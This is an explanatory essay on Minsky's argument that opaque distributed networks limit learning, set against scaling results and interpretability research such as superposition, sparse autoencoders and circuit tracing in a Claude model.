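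His second reason is that a network has trouble forming new hypotheses "because the old hypotheses themselves are not 'formulated'". People often form a new hypothesis by changing one part of an old one, which is impossible if the old one has no separate parts. Minsky quoted his own remark from *The Society of Mind* that the idea of a thing with no parts gives us nothing to use as "pieces of explanation".

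From these two reasons he concluded that "distributed learning ultimately limits growth". He wrote that homogeneous networks "should eventually start to fail" on larger problems, which he softened to "eventually may tend to fail" when the essay was reprinted a year later. He argued that this would happen unless some mechanism worked against the accumulation of many weak connections and favored simplification and localization inside the network. He repeated the condition a few sentences later, writing that a distributed system needs to "crystallize its knowledge into lucid representations" of its new sub-concepts. If a network can do that, nothing in his argument implies that its learning will slow down.

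Minsky also never said how large a network would have to be before it failed. He wrote that, for all anyone knew, the sizes at which such systems crash "are quite large enough for our purposes". This was a sensible hedge in 1990, but it means that the success of any particular network can't refute his argument.

Minsky raised explanation mainly as a complaint about colleagues. He wrote that many connectionist writers seemed to rejoice in representations in which "even they are unable to discern the significant parts and relationships". He treated a puzzled researcher much like any other outside system that couldn't interpret the network. This obscures an ambiguity in the word "lucid", which can mean usable by other parts of the network or understandable to people. One part of a network might use a concept that another part has formed, because training has adjusted the weights between them,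 while a person looking at the same weights can't identify the concept. The network could then continue to grow even if people couldn't explain it at all.

### What an intermediate concept adds

Minsky's best illustration of a useful sub-concept comes from earlier in the essay, where he was criticizing logic. With "v" for "or", and letters side by side for "and", his three expressions are:

A v B v C v D

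AB v AC v AD v BC v BD v CD

ABC v ABD v ACD v BCD

He proposed rewriting the expressions as S(1), S(2) and S(3), where S(n) means that at least n of the four statements are true. S(2), for example, is also true when three or four of them are.

No term appears in more than one of the expressions, so to turn the second into the third a program must delete six terms and write four new ones. In the S notation it only has to change a 2 to a 3. The difference in work grows quickly with the number of statements. For twenty statements, "at least ten" takes 184,756 terms, and changing it to "at least eleven" means replacing all of them with 167,960 others, while in the S notation the program still changes only one number.

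The notation also makes it easier to guess well. Suppose a learner finds that "at least two" accepts too many cases. If it has the idea of counting, it can try "at least three" next. A learner that has only the list can try changing a term, but deleting AB produces a condition that accepts every pair except A and B, and adding ABC has no effect because the list already accepts anything that contains AB. This learner would have to make many such changes at once to reach the next sensible hypothesis.

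Counting is an intermediate concept in Minsky's sense, bigger than a single statement but smaller than the whole condition, so it can be reused. If S(n) means "at least n", then "exactly two" is S(2) without S(3), and "an odd number" is S(1) without S(2), or S(3) without S(4). The compact two-layer network for parity reused tests of the same kind.

This example counts against symbols more than against networks. A single connectionist unit can represent "at least two of four" if its weights are all 1 and its threshold is 2, and raising the threshold to 3 gives "at least three". Unequal weights can also work. With weights of 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.8, thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 give "at least one", "at least two" and "at least three". The unit represents the concept, and anyone who knows that its threshold sets a count can adjust it, but the rest of the system has no information about what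 the threshold means.

In the passage on opacity, Minsky similarly noted that symbolic systems sometimes replace the structure of a logical function with a "locally senseless canonical form". This makes some calculations easier but scatters the knowledge of how the function was put together. Very large computer-generated proofs can be hard to follow for the same reason. He thought useful structure disappears when the elements of a representation are either too small or too large to mean anything by themselves.

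### The assumptions in a random program

If the choice of notation determines which hypotheses lie close together, a learner starts with preferences whether or not anyone intended them. Minsky had made this point in the 1960s to Gerald Sussman, then a seventeen-year-old MIT student and later a prominent computer scientist. According to Levy (2010), in *Hackers*, Sussman told Minsky that his program used a randomizing technique because he didn't want the machine to have any preconceived notions. Minsky answered, "Well, it has them, it's just that you don't know what they are."

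According to Levy, Minsky then told Sussman that the important thing was to avoid randomness and work out how to plan things. Levy does not describe Sussman's program as a neural network. That detail appears in a joke version that the computer designer Danny Hillis wrote in the style of a Zen koan, in which Sussman is training a randomly wired network to play tic-tac-toe. Minsky shuts his eyes, and when Sussman asks why, Minsky replies, "So that the room will be empty."

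Minsky himself once had hopes for randomly wired networks. In an interview for Web of Stories, he recalled working in about 1949 on a theory of reinforcement learning in a random network, the idea behind SNARC. He told *The New Yorker* in 1981, as quoted on the quotations page *Marvin Minsky*, that he had naively thought a big enough network "might get lucky" and become able to picture things in its head. He eventually concluded that the idea was either wrong or needed "thousands or millions of neurons", more than he could afford to build.

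Later mathematical work supports what Minsky told Sussman. Random starting weights do not make a network neutral, because someone has to choose the distribution they are drawn from. Abbe and his colleagues found that this choice determined whether gradient descent could learn the parity of all the input bits, although either distribution might have looked like a harmless default.

These hidden assumptions belong to the learning method, while the charge of opacity concerns what a network has learned, so fully understanding one would not explain the other. The two are related because an unnoticed assumption is harder to correct, and Minsky objected to "neutral" architectures largely because nobody had examined their assumptions.

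### Brains and other opaque systems

Minsky suspected that reading a neural network was so hard that even human brains had evolved little ability to read their own networks, and he thought the insights people gain from meditation and self-examination are seldom genuine. He ended the essay by arguing that people have so little consciousness because their brains are still mostly connectionist.

Minsky meant something modest by consciousness. Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, reports that during a visit in 1993 Minsky called it a "low-grade system for keeping records". By that standard, Minsky said, programs in LISP, a programming language much used in AI, are "extremely conscious", because one can retrace their processing. But an engineer can also save every number that a neural network computes and run the calculation again. The resulting record is complete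 but explains nothing, so a process can be retraceable without being intelligible.

If brains are opaque, as Minsky conceded, and people still go on learning, opacity alone can't be what stops a system from growing. Minsky answered that a brain is not one uniform network. He wrote that most of the agents in *The Society of Mind* need to work only on scales so small that each seems "no more than a toy". Each can be opaque, provided the whole is not too "delocalized". So the limit he proposed applies to the size of a single uniform network, and an assembly of opaque parts could avoid it.

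Schoeman (2025), in *Epistemic opacity*, takes the comparison with brains further and suggests that people who treat networks as models of brains may come to see opacity as a natural result of complexity rather than a defect. That could explain why opacity is so common, but it doesn't make opacity harmless. Doctors don't understand every process in a brain either, but they still want to know what has gone wrong in a damaged one.

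Minsky also accepted that opaque methods are often good enough. People constantly make decisions by "adding up the evidence", and he noted that analyzing those decisions often wouldn't be worth the time, even for someone able to do it. He expected to find incomprehensible representations at every level of the mind, since a typical agent merely exploits what other agents can do, "knowing virtually nothing of how it is done".

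A part of a system that uses only the answer to whether something is an apple can ignore the weights. The complaint about access therefore applies mainly when the answer is wrong, or when that part has to combine the knowledge behind the answer with something else. A legible system could correct a wrong answer by changing the faulty piece, but an opaque one has to go back to training.

### The number 12

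Minsky returned to the subject in *The Emotion Machine* (2006). In the 1980s, most researchers had given up trying to collect millions of fragments of commonsense knowledge and had turned to what he called "baby machines", which were supposed to learn everything for themselves. Some of these machines had learned to recognize patterns, but he didn't think any had developed more reflective ways of thinking. In a draft of the book, Minsky (2005) attributed this mainly to their designers' decision to represent knowledge numerically. His examples included neural networks, perceptrons, fuzzy logic and statistical learning programs.

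Minsky called a single number "opaque" because it does not show the evidence that led to it. Someone who sees only the number 12 can't tell whether it came from 5 plus 7 or 27 minus 15, or whether it counts eggs or years. A machine that represents apples with numbers might therefore recognize an apple but could not reason about it. He contrasted this with a semantic network, a diagram of concepts joined by labeled links, in which another process can look up where to find an apple or what to use it for. He concluded that numerical representations limit mental growth because they have no parts that the rest of the mind can use to build more elaborate explanations.

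In 1990 Minsky had blamed opacity chiefly on spreading knowledge over too many connections. His later argument, which blamed the numbers themselves, is weaker. A sum loses information about the numbers that were added, but a network can pass on those numbers along with the sum. If one unit holds 5, another holds 7 and a third holds their total, a later layer connected to all three can still distinguish 5 plus 7 from 9 plus 3. The networks behind current language models pass long lists of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds its results to what it received instead of replacing it.

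The word "apple" is also opaque by itself. A program can get no meaning from its letters until it follows the word's links to other words. Minsky held that a thing's meaning lies in how it connects to other things we know. The main advantage of a semantic network is that its links have labels. In a neural network, each link has only a strength, so another program has to work out what kind of relationship the link represents.

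Minsky was a little more cautious in the published book, judging by the passages quoted in *need to integrate different approaches to AI (Minsky)* (2008). He only "suspects" there that numerical knowledge was the main reason the baby machines stopped developing, and he says it seems safe to assume that many low-level processes in the brain use some form of connectionist network. But he complains that the popularity of such networks had held back the search for higher-level ideas about how the mind works. He did not test his diagnosis against simpler explanations, such as that the machines were too small or had too little experience to learn from.

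### What makes a network opaque

Numbers alone can't be the cause of opacity. The perceptron that computes parity with masks uses only numerical weights, yet it is completely legible. Written out without numbers, the condition "at least ten of twenty" has 184,756 terms, and nobody could read them and see what they amount to.

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard asks which of five common properties of deep networks are sufficient for each of two kinds of opacity. He argues that each kind stems from only one of the five. If he is right, changing many of the features that people blame for opacity may not reduce it, and anyone who proposes a remedy would first have to say which kind of opacity it is meant to address.

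In his 2009 account, the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge. Opacity therefore depends on who is trying to know the process, and the same network can be opaque to its users but less so to an engineer with the right tools. Minsky's complaint fits this definition if the person is replaced by another part of the same system, but a method that makes the network less opaque to one may not do so for the other.

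*Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) contrasts what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called "knowledge how", such as knowing how to ride a bicycle, with knowledge that comes with a rationale. It concludes that deep networks produce knowledge how but, because they are opaque, do not generally produce knowledge with a rationale, though there may be special cases. That agrees with Minsky's picture of agents that exploit one another's skills without understanding them. He would have added that a mind can't get far on knowledge how alone, because it needs a rationale to take apart and reuse when it meets a new problem. This claim is also about learning, so one can compare it with what happened when people built much larger networks.

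### What happened as networks grew

In 1990, Minsky judged networks to be far weaker than symbolic systems at reasoning toward goals, parsing sentences and analyzing causes. In *Part VI. Common Sense*, a draft chapter for *The Emotion Machine*, he wrote that no machine could yet "read a book, clean a house, or baby-sit". In *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, a November 2010 interview with NOVA, he said that no machine he had heard of could answer a question that depended on knowing that you can pull something with a string but can't push it with one. He also said he didn't think AI would come about "without a good architecture", by which he meant twenty or thirty ways of solving different kinds of problems and a higher-level device for choosing among them.

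Current language models can answer the question about the string and explain that the string would bend. A correct answer is weak evidence, since the interview has been on the web for years and a model could have learned the answer there. But the models also answer new questions of the same kind, and they summarize and discuss books. Cleaning a house and looking after a baby are less useful tests of his argument, because they also require a capable body.

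A better test is whether learning slowed as networks got larger. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks ranging from fewer than a thousand weights to 1.5 billion and measured how badly each predicted the next piece of a text. When neither data nor computing time was the bottleneck, the error L fell with the number of weights N roughly as

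L ∝ N^(−0.076).

Ten times as many weights therefore reduced the error by about 16 percent, since 10^(−0.076) is about 0.84. In one sense learning did slow down, because each further 16 percent reduction required another tenfold increase in weights. But Kaplan and his colleagues found a smooth curve, with no size at which the networks stopped improving. The curve doesn't directly show which problems a network can solve, because a small improvement in predicting text can accompany a large improvement on a difficult task.

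*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, looked at difficult tasks more directly. It measured each model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. On METR's tasks, which mostly involved software, the horizon rose from a few seconds for models of 2019 to about an hour in March 2025, doubling about every seven months. By late 2026, METR had found it growing faster still. If these systems were approaching a limit on complexity, one would expect the growth to slow.

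This evidence isn't a clean test of a single uniform network, because the later models that METR measured can write out their reasoning, keep notes, run programs and read the results. A plan written in words is a "formulated" hypothesis in Minsky's sense, because the model can return to it and change one part. Written notes also provide some of the short-term memory that he said networks lacked. Some of the recent growth may therefore have come from adding what he asked for, in a form he didn't expect. But Kaplan and his colleagues tested networks without any of these aids, and those also improved steadily.

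### Whether the prediction failed

The simplest reading is that Minsky was wrong. For at least twenty years, he expected large homogeneous networks to run into trouble. A language model is much closer to the "minimal architectures" he warned about than to the diverse society he recommended. It has a built-in way to select relevant information from earlier in the text, so it is not quite the kind of network he described. But it repeats the same few kinds of layer throughout, and nobody gives it separate hand-designed agencies for space, social motives or planning. Anyone who followed his advice in 1990 would have put much less effort into the approach that eventually worked.

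The other reading starts from Minsky's condition that large networks would need to form intermediate concepts. If they do form them as they learn, their success confirms that part of his argument. A small sign of this came before he wrote the essay, when Rumelhart and his colleagues trained a network on two family trees and one hidden unit came to represent a person's generation, although the input did not include it. Researchers have since found many identifiable features inside much larger networks.

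Ordinary training could plausibly produce such concepts without a special mechanism. For example, a network that predicts billions of sentences about families with a limited number of weights can do better by representing generations once and reusing that representation than by learning each case separately. The pressure to simplify would then come from the variety of the data, whereas Minsky looked for it in the architecture. The proofs about parity also suggest this, because supplying the intermediate results during training made a nearly impossible task manageable for a fairly uniform network.

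This reading becomes true by definition if every success counts as proof that a network must have formed the right concepts, because no result could then count against Minsky. The evidence has to come from inside the network. Researchers would have to find a concept there, show that the network uses it for several different tasks, and show that disturbing it damages those tasks in the expected way. If a network solved equally hard problems with a huge collection of special cases and nothing reusable, Minsky's argument would be wrong even with its condition attached. A single model could also use general concepts for some subjects and special cases for others.

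Minsky's forecast that uniform networks would fail past a certain size looks wrong for every size that people have tried. He refused to name a size, so the forecast could still hold for larger networks, but that doesn't make it useful as practical advice. His conditional claim, that a learner needs reusable concepts of intermediate size to solve hard problems, is still plausible, and the success of large networks neither confirms nor refutes it. Nor is a more capable network evidence against his argument about access and explanation, because it may have formed exactly the concepts he wanted and still store them as numbers that neither people nor other programs can read without further work.

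## Reading features and circuits out of trained networks

Researchers have to look inside a large network to find out whether it forms the reusable concepts that Minsky thought it needed. They were already doing this with small networks before he wrote the 1990 essay, and some of the first results were encouraging.

### Early attempts

The network that learned two family trees had one input unit for each of 24 people and one for each of 12 relationships. Given "Colin" and "mother", it had to switch on the output unit for Victoria. Nothing in the input indicated that Colin was English. But the 24 units for people fed into only six hidden units, and after 1,500 passes through the training facts, Geoffrey Hinton could tell from the weights what several of them represented. One represented generations, another separated the English family from the Italian one, and a third recorded the branch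 of the family. The two trees had the same shape and most of the hidden units ignored nationality, so what the network learned about one family also helped with the other.

To make the weights easier to read, Hinton and his colleagues shrank each one by 0.2 percent after every update, so that only weights that kept reducing the error stayed large.

In 1991, Dean Pomerleau was training a network at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a Humvee using camera images of 30 by 32 pixels. According to a 2016 article in *Nature*, the network drove well until it came to a bridge and swerved, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. Although the network had just a handful of hidden units, he found the fault only by feeding it many different images and recording how it steered. The network had been following the grass beside the road, and the bridge had no grass. Minsky thought parts of the brain deal with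 one another in a similar way, by forming rough models of each other from the outside.

### Translating networks into rules

During the 1990s, many researchers tried to translate trained networks into the IF-THEN rules of symbolic systems. The obvious method is to search for every combination of inputs that pushes a unit over its threshold and write each one down as a rule. For a unit that needs any ten of its twenty inputs, this produces an unreadable list of rules, which Minsky's counting notation avoids. In 1993, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik published an algorithm that looks for rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions are true", which is almost the same notation as Minsky's.

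Suppose a trained unit has inputs A, B, C, D and E with weights 4.1, 3.9, 4.0, 0.7 and 0.5, and a threshold of 5. The algorithm first groups inputs with similar weights, which puts A, B and C in one group and D and E in another. It replaces each weight with its group's average, 4.0 or 0.6. Then it looks for groups to remove, in one version by dropping any group whose inputs can be set to zero without changing the unit's answer on any training example. If it drops D and E, it readjusts the threshold while keeping the remaining weights fixed, and writes the result as the rule "at least 2 of A, B and C".

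This rule agrees with the original unit on 29 of the 32 possible inputs. It is wrong when D, E and exactly one of A, B and C are on, because the unit's total is then between 5.1 and 5.3. A second rule, "at least 1 of A, B and C, and both D and E", would cover those three cases. Researchers use "fidelity" to mean the share of inputs on which the rules and the network agree. One rule gives a fidelity of 91 percent and two rules give 100 percent, so the second is worth adding. In a network with hundreds of units, gaining the last few percent can take so many extra rules that nobody could read the result.

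Towell and Shavlik tested their algorithm on two problems of finding functional sites in DNA, and the rules it extracted were about as accurate as the networks. But they had built those networks from rules supplied by experts, so the hidden units had names from the start. In an ordinary network, the algorithm might produce "at least 2 of hidden units 3, 7 and 12", which doesn't explain much because those units have no names.

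In 1996, Mark Craven and Shavlik described Trepan, an algorithm that explains a network without examining its hidden units. It feeds inputs to the network and fits a decision tree to the outputs. The tree can have high fidelity, meaning that its outputs closely match the network's, and still compute them in a completely different way. Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the process that actually produced an output, is a stricter standard, and meeting it requires examining the hidden units.

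### Superposition

Hidden units are hard to name partly because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed an explanation. It treated a feature, a pattern of activity that stands for something identifiable, as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can represent more than two features if their directions are not all at right angles, which is called superposition.

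With three features, the best arrangement in two dimensions is to point them 120 degrees apart, for example along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies the two units' activities by the numbers in that feature's direction and adds the results. Reading feature 2 when only feature 1 is active should give 0 but gives 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. This unwanted −0.5 is called interference. In the notation of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), the layer stores the features f as x = Wf and the network recovers them as

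f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b),

where the columns of W are the feature directions, b is an adjustable constant, and ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into 0. With b at 0, the results are:

| Active features | Activity of the two units | Readings for features 1, 2 and 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
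| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone is recovered perfectly. Two features active together are recovered at half strength, and all three together cancel out. So the arrangement works well only if the features are rarely active at the same time. If each is active independently on 1 percent of inputs, then about 1 percent of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active half the time, the figure is 57 percent. Most things a language model might represent, such as a particular city or chemical, are absent from nearly every sentence.

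Interference of −0.5 is also easy to remove because it is negative. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) notes that positive interference is the harmful kind, since it looks like a weak version of a feature that isn't there. Elhage and his colleagues found that small networks still develop positive interference when features are rare enough. They trained networks to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were often active, a network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposites, and at 90 percent it arranged all five as a pentagon. Neighbors in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so each produces a false reading of about 0.31 in the next. A negative b can remove the false reading, but it also weakens the true one.

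The number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another can grow exponentially with the number of units, each of which adds a dimension. Elhage and his colleagues suggested that real networks may be "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks", though they wrote that it was very unclear how far their small examples generalize.

Superposition gives a concrete reason for the opacity that Minsky attributed to distributed representations. In the triangle, the first unit's activity is 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for either of the other two, so the unit can't be labeled with a single feature. A unit in the next layer can still pick out feature 2 in one step if it has the right weights.

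### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, one way to find them is to train a second network to look for them. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the equations of a common version:

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations at one layer, and z is a much longer list with one number for each dictionary entry. The function σ sets an entry to 0 unless it reaches a learned threshold. The second equation adds up the directions of the active entries to give x̂, an approximate copy of x. Training adjusts the weights, constants and thresholds to minimize

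L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀,

where the first term measures the error in the copy, ‖z‖₀ counts the active entries, and λ is the price of each one.

Suppose the dictionary contains the triangle's three true directions. When feature 2 is active, the encoder calculates −0.5, 1 and −0.5, the threshold removes the negative numbers, and the decoder reproduces x exactly with a penalty of λ. A dictionary that described the same point as "0.5 to the left and 0.87 up" would need two entries and incur a penalty of 2λ. The penalty therefore favors the directions that produced the data, but it can also mislead. If features 1 and 2 always occurred together, a single entry for the pair would incur a smaller penalty than one for each.

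Researchers don't specify in advance what each entry in the autoencoder's list should mean. To label an entry, they collect the passages that activate it most strongly and write a description, or have a language model write one. They can test the label by setting the entry to a chosen value while the original model runs. They then decode the altered list and add back the original error, x − x̂, so that nothing else changes. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models. When they set the feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

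### From features to circuits

An autoencoder finds what a layer represents but not how the network computed it. To trace the computation, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of features and the connections between them. In a transformer, attention layers move information between positions in a text. They alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of ordinary units that process the information at each position. A transcoder is a sparse substitute for an MLP. It predicts the MLP's output from its input, using features that are mostly inactive.

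Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. The features at layer ℓ are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ),

where JumpReLU is the same kind of threshold as in the autoencoder. The predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ is the sum, over that layer and all earlier layers ℓ′, of W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^ℓ′. Training again balances accuracy against sparsity, by minimizing

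Σ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c·‖W_dec,i‖·a_i),

in which y is the true output of an MLP, ŷ is the prediction, and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature costs about λ however strong it is.

Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder produces a "replacement model". For a small 18-layer model, the largest version had 10 million features and chose the same next word or word fragment as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. Ameisen and his colleagues had left out easy cases, keeping only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence, but a replacement that disagrees half the time still can't simply stand in for the original.

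They therefore build a more exact substitute for each prompt they want to study. They run the original model, record its attention patterns and how it rescales its activations, and hold these fixed. They also measure the transcoder's error at every point and add it back as an unexplained correction called an "error node". The substitute now gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and the direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is the source's activity a_s times the weight w between them, or a_s·w. A source with activity 2 and weight 0.3 contributes 0.6, and these contributions add up to the target's total before its threshold.

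The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which in producing a particular output. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so a program removes the least important ones, typically leaving a tenth of the nodes and reducing the share of behavior explained by 20 percent. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. The error nodes force the outputs to match the original model's, so the match is not evidence that the graph is faithful. To test that, researchers must change features in the original model and check whether the effects are the ones the graph predicts.

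### Dallas, Texas and Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or through a memorized link between the two cities. The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin", and there was also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

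After fixing the labels and groups, Lindsey and his colleagues suppressed each group of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for saying a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

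In a more demanding test, they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Substituting a place that wasn't a US state sometimes took a stronger intervention. These experiments changed one part of a chain of reasoning and the answer changed to match, much as when Minsky changed S(2) to S(3). That would be hard to explain if the model had only memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

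The model also used some features in more than one language. Lindsey and his colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and 20 of the 27 features they had identified as multilingual were active on all three prompts. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the appropriate language each time. However, they had to set the new features to six times their normal activity, which put the model in a state it would never reach by itself.

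### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Addition gives a clearer view of a circuit because researchers can test a feature on every pair of two-digit numbers instead of guessing its meaning from examples. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and his colleagues found that Haiku works along parallel paths. One path estimates the sum's rough size, combining "about 36" and "about 60" into "about 92". Another uses only the last digits, combining a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths favor 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

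The features that combine last digits work like entries in a memorized addition table. The model needs this intermediate step before it can recognize a particular sum, for the same reason that a single unit can't compute "exclusive or". Suppose a feature only adds a contribution from each of the two numbers and is active when the total exceeds a threshold. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. So if it is active for both sums that equal 5, it must also be active for at least one that equals 4 or 6.

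When the researchers suppressed the features for a last digit, the last-digit path weakened but the rough-size path stayed mostly intact. With the 6 in 36 suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 in 59 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. So the experiments support the division into paths better than they support any exact account of what each path calculates.

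The entry for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no addition problem. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active where a measurement started at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volumes are counted from 1959, when the model had to predict the year, 1995. When Lindsey and his colleagues replaced the entry with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

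This is close to the evidence that Minsky's argument about intermediate concepts requires. The researchers found a part that the network uses for different tasks, and changing it altered the answers in the expected way. But it is one well-chosen feature, and they tested only some of the uses they observed by intervention. The addition circuit as a whole also looks more like a collection of rough rules than a single general procedure, and almost none of its features represent the complete answer until the last few layers. A network can evidently combine reusable parts with memorized cases in the same calculation.

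### Where the explanations run out

Lindsey and his colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they wrote that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is that the method takes attention as given. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", a model can complete the name by finding an earlier "Aunt" and copying the word after it. The graph shows "Sally" leading to "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B but didn't show how the model recognized 1945 as correct.

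Dictionary entries can also be too narrow. Ameisen and his colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and larger dictionaries made the features more specific. Grouping features by hand helps, but the resulting concept then depends partly on the judgment of the person who grouped them.

The dictionary also fails to reproduce part of the activity, which researchers call dark matter. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7 percent, with an average of 235 features active at each position. In the graph for one disguised request for malicious software, almost every node at the disguised words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model had refused. For autoencoders, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that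 a linear formula can predict about half of the error, and over 90 percent of its size, from the original activations. The other half appears to contain fewer features that a dictionary has yet to learn than the predictable half does. If so, a bigger dictionary won't remove all of it.

The graphs are also less reliable across many layers. Changing features had reasonably similar effects on the substitute and original models one layer after the change, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. When Ameisen and his colleagues tested a group of features, they usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes agreement with the graph more likely.

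### Interpretable features in random networks

A dictionary entry with a convincing label may have nothing to do with what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. A language model described what activated each entry, then used the description to judge whether words marked in new passages activated it. In the larger models, the entries from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones.

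A random network can't predict text, but it still turns the same word into the same pattern of activity as long as the input for that word stays the same, and an entry that responds to a single word is easy to describe. When Heap and his colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random pattern instead, the scores fell to nearly chance. They also found a difference that the scores didn't reflect, which was that entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words in trained networks but stayed tied to one or a few in random ones.

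The result undermines any claim based on labels alone. It weakens the Dallas experiment much less, because the evidence there is that swapping features changed a correct answer into another appropriate one, and a random network has no correct answers to change.

Dictionaries are also hard to check because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare them with. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, and they recovered only 9 percent of them. Artificial data may be harder or easier than real activations, but such a low figure makes it risky to treat a dictionary as an inventory of a network's features.

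### Are the features useful?

If autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, those concepts should help with practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on the task of recognizing harmful requests from users. The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a single unit like the one for apples, which takes a layer's activations as its inputs. The researchers trained probes on about 4,000 examples and tested them on different sets of requests, including some disguised with tricks that had not appeared in training.

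The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A probe limited to one entry from an autoencoder failed to fit even the training examples. A probe with about twenty entries fitted them well but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. Further training of the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's copy of the activations, which suggests that the copy had lost relevant information. The team decided to make basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, though it had found them helpful for spotting misleading patterns in its own data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* similarly reports that adding autoencoders to simpler probing methods gave no consistent improvement.

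*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for recognizing 500 concepts in text and for steering two Gemma models to include them in their answers. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the instruction and including the concept, and a 0 on any of these made the combined score 0. Asking for the concept in the prompt averaged 0.894, and autoencoders averaged 0.165. The recognition score was how often a method rated a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Autoencoders scored 0.695, and the difference between the average activations of passages with and without the concept scored 0.942.

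Poor labels explain part of this. When Wu and his colleagues used labeled examples to choose the best entry for each concept, recognition rose to 0.917, close to the leading methods. But steering did not improve, so an entry that reliably detects a concept doesn't necessarily produce it.

Jørgensen and Hansen reply that better labels can also help with steering. They matched entries to the tags people had put on their posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and chose a separate strength for each entry. On several sites, steering then came close to LoRA, a method that retrains a model through a small set of added weights, but prompting was still better. Because they kept only the 50 best matches at a time, the result shows that some entries work well, but not that a typical one does. They also call steering "controlled damage" to a model and consider it mainly useful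 for testing whether a label is right.

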